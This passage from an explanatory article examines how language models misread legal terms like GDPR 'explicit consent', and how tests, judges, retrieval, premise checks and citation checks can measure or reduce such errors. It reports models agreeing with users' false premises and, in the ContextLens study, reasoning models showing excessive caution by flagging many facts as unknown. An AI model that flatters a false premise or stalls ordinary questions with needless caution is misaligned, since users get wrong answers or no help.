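To explain why law had the highest error rate, the test would also have to cover other subjects, since they use technical terms too. For example, one of the Purdue claims is that every blockchain transaction is anonymous, and "anonymous" has a technical meaning. Spelled out, the claim would be that nobody can link a blockchain transaction to a person, which is still false. Suppose that spelling out the terms cut the error rate from 30% to 18% in law and from 15% to 12% in other subjects. The gap would shrink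 from 15 percentage points to six, so the terms would account for nine of the 15 points.

### Experiments that come close

Nobody seems to have published a substitution test on legal questions. In the closest experiments, Wu and Xiao gave or withheld a term's definition but left the term in place. They also did this with the redefinition items from the Inverse Scaling contest. GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra nearly always used the new meaning when given the redefinition, but both used the usual meaning on about 98% of the items when Wu and Xiao deleted it. Only the definition had changed, so it must have caused the difference. The consent items are designed for the same kind of control.

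*TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, changes the language of the whole question. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate multiple-choice questions from 2024 into English and Simplified Chinese, with a court glossary for the English legal terms, and tested GPT-4o on them. Average accuracy stayed about the same, though it rose in English on a few statutes, including the act that requires public servants to declare their property. The paper attributes the improvement on that act to its American origins, which give its terms close English equivalents. That may be right, but translation changes every word in a question, and with many statutes to compare, a few will improve by chance.

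*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) tested GPT-3 on artificial statutes that defined invented words such as "parkinse" and "oxideney". Each prompt gave one fact and asked whether a particular subsection applied. GPT-3 did poorly even on simple questions, although the words had no everyday meaning that it could use instead of the definition. The model is long obsolete, but an invented word would also be useful in the consent test. The prompt could define "parkinse consent" as consent given in a statement that the person writes, says or ticks, and ask whether consent to the newsletter must be parkinse. If a model answered correctly but failed when the prompt gave the same definition for "explicit", the familiar word would probably be the cause.

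### Separating a tendency to agree from a failure to distinguish

The Purdue question, "I've heard of this claim: ... Is it true?", may encourage a chatbot to agree. The test should include every claim in both that form and a neutral one, such as "Is the following statement true or false?", with the order reversed to "false or true" in half of the runs. Plain wording is safest. In *Prompting from the bench*, the models gave 5,974 answers that went against their own majority verdict on the same scenario. The plain "yes or no" question produced 188 of these, and the question that asked whether the model disagreed with a statement produced 1,256.

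Including true claims makes it possible to measure a tendency to agree. Let H be the share of true claims that the model accepts and F the share of false claims that it accepts. Psychologists who study perception use two measures that combine them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(95%) is about 1.64. The first measure, d′, shows how well the model distinguishes true claims from false ones, and is zero if the model accepts both equally often. The second, c, is negative if the model tends to accept claims and positive if it tends to reject them.

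Suppose a model accepts 95% of true claims and 50% of false ones. Then d′ ≈ 1.64 − 0 = 1.64, and c ≈ −(1.64 + 0) / 2 = −0.82, which is a strong tendency to agree. A model with the same d′ and no bias would accept about 79% of true claims and 21% of false ones. In a test with only false claims, like the Purdue study, the first model's error rate would be 50% and the second's about 21%, even though they distinguish true from false equally well.

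Real models differ this much, and they don't always lean towards answering yes. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* tested models on 4,618 genuine definitions from an international standard and a faulty version of each, asking whether each definition was correct. The first two columns of figures below are the study's results, and d′ and c are calculated from them.

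| Model | Genuine definitions accepted (H) | Faulty definitions accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 37.0% | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 3.9% | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 3.8% | 0.79 | 1.38 |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected almost every definition, genuine or faulty. A test with only faulty definitions would have made it look nearly perfect and Claude Opus 4.6 look poor, even though Opus was better at telling the two kinds apart. No comparable test exists for legal claims, so it isn't known whether current models tend to accept or reject them too readily.

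A model that takes "explicit" to mean "clear" accepts one of the two true consent claims with the term and one of the two false ones. H and F are then both 50%, so d′ and c are both zero. A model that agrees with everything also has a d′ of zero, but its c is strongly negative. The formulas don't work when a share is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. A model that accepted all of 20 true claims and 20 false ones would then have a c of about −1.98.

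### How many questions the test needs

The number of questions depends on how large a difference the test has to detect. By convention, researchers choose a sample that gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If the error rates in two groups of questions are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average, each group needs about

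n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

A study needs about 199 questions per group to distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 10%, and far fewer if the difference is larger. In the first Purdue experiment, ChatGPT's error rates were about 43% on the law claims and 13% on the rest. Detecting a difference that large takes about 34 questions per group, but the law category had 14.

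Those figures assume that the two groups contain different questions. A substitution test can use fewer claims because each claim appears in both versions, which removes the differences in difficulty between claims. The number needed depends on how often the two versions of a claim produce different results. Suppose a model gets 7% of claims wrong in both versions, 13% wrong only with the term, and 3% wrong only with the meaning spelled out. The error rates are again 20% and 10%, but about 124 claims are enough. McNemar's test is the standard method for such pairs, and Manrique and colleagues used it to compare models that had answered the same questions.

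It's worth asking each question more than once, because a single answer can be a fluke, but repetition doesn't replace a larger set of questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 questions distilled from real court cases. When given an identical question again, the models sometimes decided for the other party, even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove random choice. These were hard questions with arguments on both sides, so answers to easier questions may be more stable.

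Running each question more times only gives a better estimate of how the model handles that question. A test that asks each of 34 questions ten times produces 340 answers. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.6, those answers contain about as much information as 340 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or 53, independent ones. A thousand runs of each question would raise that only to about 57. Treating the 340 answers as independent would make a chance difference look like a real one.

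The same problem affects the eight consent claims. They all depend on one term, so a model that misreads it will probably get several wrong. The analysis should average the runs of each claim and then treat each term as a unit. One way is to draw terms at random from the full list, with replacement, recalculate the effect, and repeat thousands of times to see how much the effect varies. Wu and Xiao calculated their confidence intervals for the made-up vocabularies this way. A test on this scale would need terms from several laws, since Article 4 of the GDPR defines only 26.

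### How people should mark the answers

If the prompt asks for "true" or "false" first, a program can grade that part, but a person still has to read the explanation, because a model can be right for the wrong reason. For example, it might reject the newsletter claim because a business doesn't always need consent. That is correct in general but irrelevant here, because the claim is only about businesses that rely on consent. In the software study, the researchers read a sample of responses and judged that four of the six models gave faulty reasons for 16% to 20% of the genuine definitions they correctly accepted.

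Legal experts can disagree widely if the marking task is too broad. To create the data for JUDGEBERT, Beauchemin and colleagues asked five law students to rate how well simplified versions of 297 insurance clauses preserved the legal meaning, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs of students gave a clause the same score only 26% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

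*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) reanalysed the ratings, counting near misses as partial agreement, and obtained an alpha of 0.33, which is still low. Three of the students averaged 7.6 and the other two 4.3, and on 63% of the clauses the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. The students saw each clause without the rest of the contract, so some of the disagreement may come from different guesses about the context.

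In the consent test, markers can judge whether, according to each answer, the newsletter needs a statement of consent. Two lawyers could independently mark each answer yes, no or unclear, and a third could settle any disagreements. Lawyers would agree more easily on this narrow question than on a score out of ten.

### Models as judges

Marking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers often use another model as the judge. Manrique and colleagues checked theirs against a team led by a legal expert, who marked 323 answers on a five-point scale without seeing the AI's scores. The two scores were within one point for 83% of the answers. The AI judge was stricter by about half a point on average, and it was most reliable at the extremes of the scale. When it gave the lowest score, the team did too 89% of the time.

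A judge that is equally strict with every answer would do little harm in a substitution test, because the strictness would largely cancel out when comparing the two versions. A judge that also confused "explicit" with "unambiguous" would be far more damaging. It would accept wrong answers to the claims that contain the term but correctly mark answers to the spelled-out claims, which would hide the effect the test is meant to find. The judge's prompt should therefore include the legal meaning and the correct answer, and lawyers should check a sample of its marks for each version separately.

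Baral shows how the marking instructions can also mislead a language model acting as a judge. *LexFlip* is a set of 373 sentences from two Quebec statutes on car insurance and road safety, each with a small edit that changes its legal effect. Some edits replace *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), and others swap the insurer and the insured or multiply an amount by ten. The edited sentences share an average of 93% of their words with the originals. Baral had a DeepSeek model rate how well each edited sentence preserved the legal meaning, using the scale that Beauchemin and colleagues had given the students. The model gave identical sentences 10 out of 10 and unrelated ones 1.06, but gave the edited sentences 6.69.

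The scale deducts one point for each error, so a sentence that reverses the law with a single word can lose very little. Baral compared prompts and found that a plain instruction without the list of error types made the judge much more sensitive to the edits. With every prompt, the judge was more lenient when "must" replaced "may" (8.02) than when "may" replaced "must" (4.72). The false claim about the newsletter is the kind of error the judge treated more leniently, because it turns something a business may do into something it must do.

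### Why text-similarity scores miss reversed meanings

Some researchers mark answers by how closely they resemble a reference answer. BERTScore, for example, converts the words of both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context, and measures how well these match. This works badly for law, where "the consent must be explicit" and "the consent need not be explicit" share most of their words but contradict each other. Manrique and colleagues found that the average BERTScores of their 15 models ranged only from 0.699 to 0.717, although the models differed widely in accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

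Baral compared how far a score falls after a reversal with how far it falls for an unrelated sentence. One version of BERTScore gave identical sentences 1.000, reversed ones 0.982 and unrelated ones 0.193. The drop after a reversal was therefore (1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193), or about 2%, of the drop for an unrelated sentence. For all seven similarity scores of this type, the figure was between 2% and 4%. It was 37% for the DeepSeek judge and 67% for an entailment model, which estimates whether each sentence follows logically from the other.

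JUDGEBERT is a scoring model that Beauchemin and colleagues trained on the students' ratings. They required it to score identical sentences at least 99% and unrelated ones no more than 1%. It failed both checks until they added such pairs to its training data, after which it passed every time. Its correlation with the expected scores also rose from 0.74 to 0.97, but the second figure comes from a test that included these easy pairs. BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94 on that test without any new training.

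Baral objects that a program counting only shared words could pass both checks, because identical sentences share every word and unrelated ones share few. The checks would also have excluded the entailment model, whose scores changed most in response to the edits, because it gave identical sentences an average score of only 0.78. Baral didn't run JUDGEBERT on the edited sentences, so its sensitivity to a reversed meaning is unknown.

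The entailment model's lead is less certain than it appears. Many of the edits involve negation or opposites, which are common in the training data for such models, and Baral had no control group of sentences that were reworded but kept the same meaning. The model may therefore have reacted to a familiar kind of edit rather than to the change in legal meaning. No lawyer rated the edits, although it's hard to dispute that replacing "must" with "may" changes a legal duty. Baral recommends using automatic scores only to decide which texts a person should review first.

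## Ways to reduce the errors

Each cause of error needs its own remedy. If a model lacks a rule or has learned an outdated version, it has to be given the current text of the law. If the user has left out an important fact, the model has to ask for it. If the question rests on a false premise, the model has to identify the premise before answering.

### Giving the model the text of the law

Putting the relevant statutes in the prompt is the most direct way to reduce errors that arise when a model recalls the law incorrectly. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) tested this in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, using essay questions that require candidates to read a long story and argue how the law applies to it. Three models answered 21 questions in three ways: with the question alone, with sample answers from earlier exams, and with both the samples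 and the relevant articles of law. A law graduate then checked every mention of a law or precedent (an earlier court decision). A mention was false if its name or number didn't match a real source, or if it misquoted one.

Across all 189 answers, 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws were false, compared with 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents. Every model had its lowest combined rate of false mentions when it had access to the statutes.

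| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 236 of 681 (34.7%) | 177 of 574 (30.8%) | 126 of 552 (22.8%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21 of 144 (14.6%) | 53 of 301 (17.6%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 103 (11.7%) | 16 of 139 (11.5%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |

*False mentions of laws and precedents.*

Claude and o3 made far fewer false mentions when the prompts included the statutes than when they included only the sample answers. GPT-4o made one more false mention, and its rate of false mentions fell only because it cited more sources. The prompts contained no precedents, and the table combines mentions of statutes and precedents, so adding the statutes may have done little to reduce false mentions of precedents, which were the most often false.

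The essays improved less. With the statutes, Claude's average mark rose from 30.4 to 37.1 out of 100, but the other two models gained only about a point each. Examiners complained about missing or incorrect statutes in 6 of the 36 answers they commented on, compared with 11 of 32 without the statutes. They complained about weak application of the law to the facts in 10 answers from each group.

All three models are now old. One of the researchers had also picked the statutes by hand, using other people's answers to the exam, whereas a chatbot has to find the right provisions without that help.

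### When the search finds the wrong passage

*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple search can be worse than none. Models read a description of a case and decided whether a law permitted the conduct, prohibited it or didn't apply. With retrieval, the model first described the case in legal terms from memory, then BM25, which looks for shared words, searched for matching provisions.

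| Model | GDPR: no search | GDPR: search | AI Act: no search | AI Act: search | HIPAA: no search | HIPAA: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72.3% | 43.4% | 49.8% | 45.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.0% | 82.4% | 49.9% | 55.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.3% | 76.6% | 61.3% | 53.5% | 77.6% | 88.3% |

*Share of cases judged correctly. HIPAA is the main US law on the privacy of medical records.*

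The search lowered accuracy on the GDPR for all three models and on the AI Act for two of them, but raised it for all three on HIPAA. When the researchers instead supplied the provisions that applied, along with notes on who was sending which data to whom, accuracy was higher than with any other method. The legal text was therefore useful, and the problem was the search. The paper attributes this to irrelevant results and the gap between everyday descriptions of a case and legal terminology.

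The GDPR figures exaggerate how much legal judgement the models lost. Of the 628 GDPR cases in the test set, 478 are violations, so a program that always answered "prohibited" would score 76%, more than Mistral scored even without the search. Some of the drop may have occurred only because the retrieved text made the models less likely to answer "prohibited". In addition, many of the permitted examples are companies' privacy policies, which don't prove that the companies obeyed the law.

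These are small models, and a stronger one lost less accuracy. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on the same cases with the same kind of search. With the search, its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.2% on the GDPR and rose from 71.2% to 74.3% on the AI Act. The paper's retrieval results for other models are unreliable because it lists identical scores under different model names in two places.

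### Keeping definitions with the passages that use them

A search can also find the right provision and miss the definition that it depends on. Suppose a gym wants to print members' photos on their membership cards and asks, "Do I need explicit consent for the photos?" A simple retrieval system would work like this:

1. The software cuts the GDPR into passages, for example one for each numbered paragraph or definition.
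2. It scores each passage by how well it matches the question.
3. It gives the model the passages with the highest scores. Article 9 is among them because it contains the words "explicit consent".
4. The model reads that Article 9 covers "biometric data" used to identify a person. A photo of a face identifies a person, so the model answers yes.

The answer is wrong because Article 4(14) limits biometric data to the results of "specific technical processing", such as the measurements a face-recognition program takes. The search leaves out this definition because it shares hardly any words with the gym's question. Even if the search found it, the definition could mislead the model, because it gives "facial images" as an example. Recital 51 clarifies that a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it with technology that can identify or authenticate a person.

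A definition-aware system would store each definition as a separate record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term | Biometric data |
| Definition | Article 4(14) of the GDPR |
| Scope | The GDPR only |
| Cross-references | Article 9(1), recital 51 |
| In application since | 25 May 2018 |

Whenever the search returned a passage, the software would look for stored terms in it, add their definitions and follow the cross-references. The scope of each definition matters because a system that matched only the words could attach the wrong definition. For example, the AI Act has its own definition of biometric data, which doesn't require that the data can identify anyone.

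Wu and Xiao's experiments show that giving models the source definitions can remove most errors on questions that depend on them. But the models received the right definition every time, so the results indicate what a perfect system could achieve. A real system would sometimes miss a term or add so many definitions that they distracted the model.

*ContextLens* includes an example of a model making an error when it was given GDPR articles without the definitions. Microsoft had emailed its users about a privacy policy update. Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the text of Article 6, which requires only "consent", and had to decide whether that ground applied. It answered that informing users is not the same as obtaining "explicit, informed, and unambiguous consent". The model added the word "explicit" itself, and the system doesn't supply Article 4, where the GDPR defines consent. The error made no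 difference here because the users hadn't consented in any way, but it would have if they had clicked "Subscribe".

### Asking for missing facts

Li and colleagues designed ContextLens for cases with incomplete descriptions. The system asks the model about each provision separately, rather than asking for an overall verdict, and lets it answer "not sure". Fixed rules then combine the answers, with specific provisions overriding general ones. If nothing clearly permits the conduct, the verdict is "prohibited".

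| Model | GDPR: ordinary prompt | GDPR: ContextLens | AI Act: ordinary prompt | AI Act: ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.2% | 91.9% | 71.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 88.9% | 58.7% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5 | 87.6% | 81.9% | 74.8% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.4% | 80.9% | 84.0% | 86.3% |

*Share of cases judged correctly.*

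The large gains on the AI Act may not carry over to real cases. The test cases were generated from the EU AI Act Compliance Checker, an official-looking online questionnaire, and ContextLens uses the same questionnaire to judge them.

On the GDPR, the three models that reason before answering (the last three in the table) did worse with ContextLens. Li and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. Gemini marked an average of 7.5 points per GDPR case as unknown, compared with 5.2 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 for Llama. DeepSeek-R1 went back and forth at length over whether a doctor's website needed data to fulfil a contract. The models also disagreed about what was missing, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement. Two graduate students with legal training found the gaps in a sample of cases plausible, but a plausible gap doesn't always affect the answer.

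Telling a model to reason step by step does not reliably reduce errors. In *PrivaCI-Bench*, telling models to list a plan and then carry it out raised Llama's accuracy on the GDPR from 85.3% to 90.3%, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 92.0% to 65.7% and DeepSeek-R1's from 90.7% to 47.9%. *PrivaCI-Bench* counted unreadable verdicts as wrong, so some of the drop may come from formatting.

It makes sense for a chatbot to ask only about facts that could change its answer. If it asked about every gap that Gemini found, a shop owner with a question about a newsletter would face seven or eight questions before getting an answer. Many people would give up or guess at the replies. The country usually matters because it determines which law applies. The date matters if the law has changed, as it did for the German tenant who objected to an eviction by email. The type of data matters because it determines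 the standard of consent, which doesn't depend on the number of subscribers.

When there are only two likely answers, the chatbot can give both in one sentence instead of asking a clarifying question, such as "No, unless the subscriber list reveals something about people's health." This stops working when several facts are missing, because three yes-or-no facts produce up to eight different answers.

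### Checking the premise

A question such as "Which article requires explicit consent for newsletters?" can lead the model to name an article because the question assumes that one exists. In a premise check, the system first lists such assumptions and rewrites the question neutrally, as "What standard of consent applies to a newsletter?" It then looks up the answer to the neutral question before replying to the user.

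Search alone is not enough to prevent these errors. In tests by Das and colleagues, even GPT-5 with retrieval made unsupported claims in answering roughly a third of the expert's false-premise questions. A separate check of the premise should help most when a model tends to agree with the user. A model that has learned the wrong legal standard will still confirm the false premise unless the search finds the right text.

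A premise check can also reject true premises. GPT-5.2 rejected most of the genuine definitions in the software terminology study, and a legal chatbot that made the same error might tell the Dublin nutrition coach that health data don't need explicit consent. Tests of a premise check therefore have to include questions with true premises.

### Checking citations

A program can check whether a cited law exists by looking it up in an official database. A model can also check whether the source supports the statement. The best models did this with 97% accuracy in Demir and Canbaz's test.

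Suppose an assistant produces 100 citations, ten of them bad, and a checker classifies both good and bad citations correctly 97% of the time. On average, it will catch 9.7 of the bad citations, miss 0.3, and wrongly flag 2.7 of the good ones, so about one warning in five is a false alarm. It would miss more if the invented citations were plausible.

Reminding users to check an answer is much less effective than checking it. The Law Gazette describes a UK judgment involving the law firm Pinsent Masons in which the judge could read the AI chat transcript. The tool had repeatedly reminded its user to verify citations against authoritative legal sources. In the article, David Howorth, a director at a document automation company, calls invented citations "the most obvious kind of AI error" because a cited rule either exists or doesn't.

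Checking citations doesn't catch omissions. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, had 22 people use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that explained websites' privacy policies. The team found problems in 60 of the chatbot's 368 answers (16.3%). Only five answers contained hallucinations, while 12 ignored or omitted relevant information, 12 repeated the policy's flattering language, and 13 were incomplete because the software had captured only part of the policy. The chatbot had the source text in nearly every case, and most of the faulty answers would have passed a check for invented sources.

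### Declining to answer

A chatbot can avoid some errors by not answering when it is unsure, provided it can tell which answers are doubtful. Wu and Xiao found that a chatbot's stated confidence is unreliable when everyday words have been redefined. *ContextLens* instead flagged cases in which the model had found no provision that clearly permitted or prohibited the conduct, and reported accuracy on the GDPR with and without these cases.

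Leaving out 26 of the 628 cases raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 80.9% to 83.2%, which implies that it had judged only seven of those 26 correctly. Declining to judge them would have avoided 19 of its 120 errors but lost seven correct answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, declining 31 cases would have avoided 17 of 106 errors but lost 14 correct answers, a much worse ratio. Over 80% of each model's errors would have remained, because in those cases the model had reached a definite verdict that was wrong.

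A refusal also leaves the user without help, and they may have nobody else to ask. "I can't tell which rule applies until I know whether the list reveals health information" is more useful than "consult a lawyer" because the user learns what to find out.

### A newsletter question from start to finish

The owner of a garden centre in Cork asks a chatbot, "Do I need explicit consent for my newsletter?" A system that combined these remedies might handle the question as follows.

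| Step | What the system does | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing facts | Asks where the subscribers live and what the newsletter is about | The owner says "gardening" and doesn't mention a separate list for people with arthritis |
| Search | Looks for the rules on consent and marketing emails | The words "explicit consent" lead to Article 9, which is about sensitive data |
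| Add definitions | Adds Article 4(11) and the Board's guidance on "explicit" | It adds the meaning from the payment services directive |
| Check the premise | Considers that the owner may only want to know whether people have to opt in | It corrects the word "explicit" and never answers that question |
| Check citations | Compares each statement with the provision it cites | Every citation is right, but the answer omits an exception |

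A good answer would be: "No. New subscribers have to agree through a clear action, such as clicking 'Subscribe' or ticking an empty box, but they don't have to give explicit consent. They could need to if a list reveals something about their health. Different rules may apply to existing customers."

The last sentence is easy to miss because it doesn't come from the GDPR. Marketing emails are also covered by the EU's 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications, which each member state has put into its own law. The directive generally requires prior consent, but a business may email its customers about similar products if they can easily object. A system that searched only the GDPR could explain "explicit" and "unambiguous" correctly but still lead the garden centre to delete customers from its mailing list whom it was allowed to email.

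Each added step can also fail. If each of the five steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all five work 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The real figure could be higher, because a later step can catch an earlier mistake, or lower if the same model carries out every step and misreads "explicit" each time.

### What providers, professional bodies and courts require

AI companies leave much of the checking to the people who pass the advice on. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit building or offering tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also prohibit automating high-stakes legal actions without human review. Neither rule stops the garden centre's owner from asking ChatGPT about the newsletter. When OpenAI introduced a similar rule in October 2025, the law firm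 Baker Donelson pointed out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that users could still ask for legal advice, and that the change was essentially meant to limit liability.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. If a business uses Claude to advise an individual on their legal rights or on what to do in a particular matter, a qualified person has to review the advice before the individual receives it, and the individual has to know that AI helped to produce it. Explaining what a law says, without applying it to someone's circumstances, is exempt. The exemption covers an explanation of Article 4(11), but Mohseni and Spanakis found that most people with a legal question want to know about their own situation. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' policy tracker entry *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

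American professional bodies hold lawyers responsible for work they do with AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, include one on verifying such work and another on AI systems that serve the public. California's State Bar also updated its guidance this year. The State Bar emphasises that lawyers must still exercise independent professional judgment, according to the Daily Journal's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (2026).

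Courts differ over how much AI they allow. The New York State Unified Court System (2026) adopted a rule on 1 June that lets lawyers prepare court papers with AI without disclosing it, but requires them to review the papers carefully. On 30 November, Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, banned AI during oral arguments and trials, including for people who represent themselves. Agraz (2026), in *Federal Judge Bans Lawyers From Using AI to Answer Questions in Court*, reports that a lawyer had repeatedly consulted an AI tool on his phone to answer the judge's questions.

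It is still unclear whether a chatbot's maker is responsible for its legal work. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a pending Illinois case in which an insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. The case concerns a woman who had settled a disability claim and later wanted to reopen it, although her lawyer had told her she couldn't. The insurer sued under a 19th-century statute about unlicensed individuals, not the 1917 act that bans companies from providing legal services, so even a clear ruling may not settle the matter for other AI companies. Kalish also cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without a lawyer.

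### What a user can do

Users can do several of the system's steps themselves. The garden centre's owner could name the law, the country, the date and the type of data, and ask an open question: "Under the GDPR and Ireland's current rules on marketing emails, what kind of consent does a gardening newsletter need from new subscribers? Quote the article, and list any exceptions." This question leaves out the word "explicit", so it contains no claim for the chatbot to agree with, and it asks for the exceptions that answers often omit.

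The next step is to read the article on an official website, along with the definitions near the start of the law. Six of the 22 people in the study by Freiberger and colleagues asked for links to the relevant passages for this purpose. The GDPR is available free on the EU's EUR-Lex website. Article 4(11) gives the ordinary standard for consent, and searching for "explicit" finds the three situations that require the stricter standard. A gardening newsletter normally involves none of them, but if its email service stores the mailing list outside the EU, it would be worth asking a second question about that.
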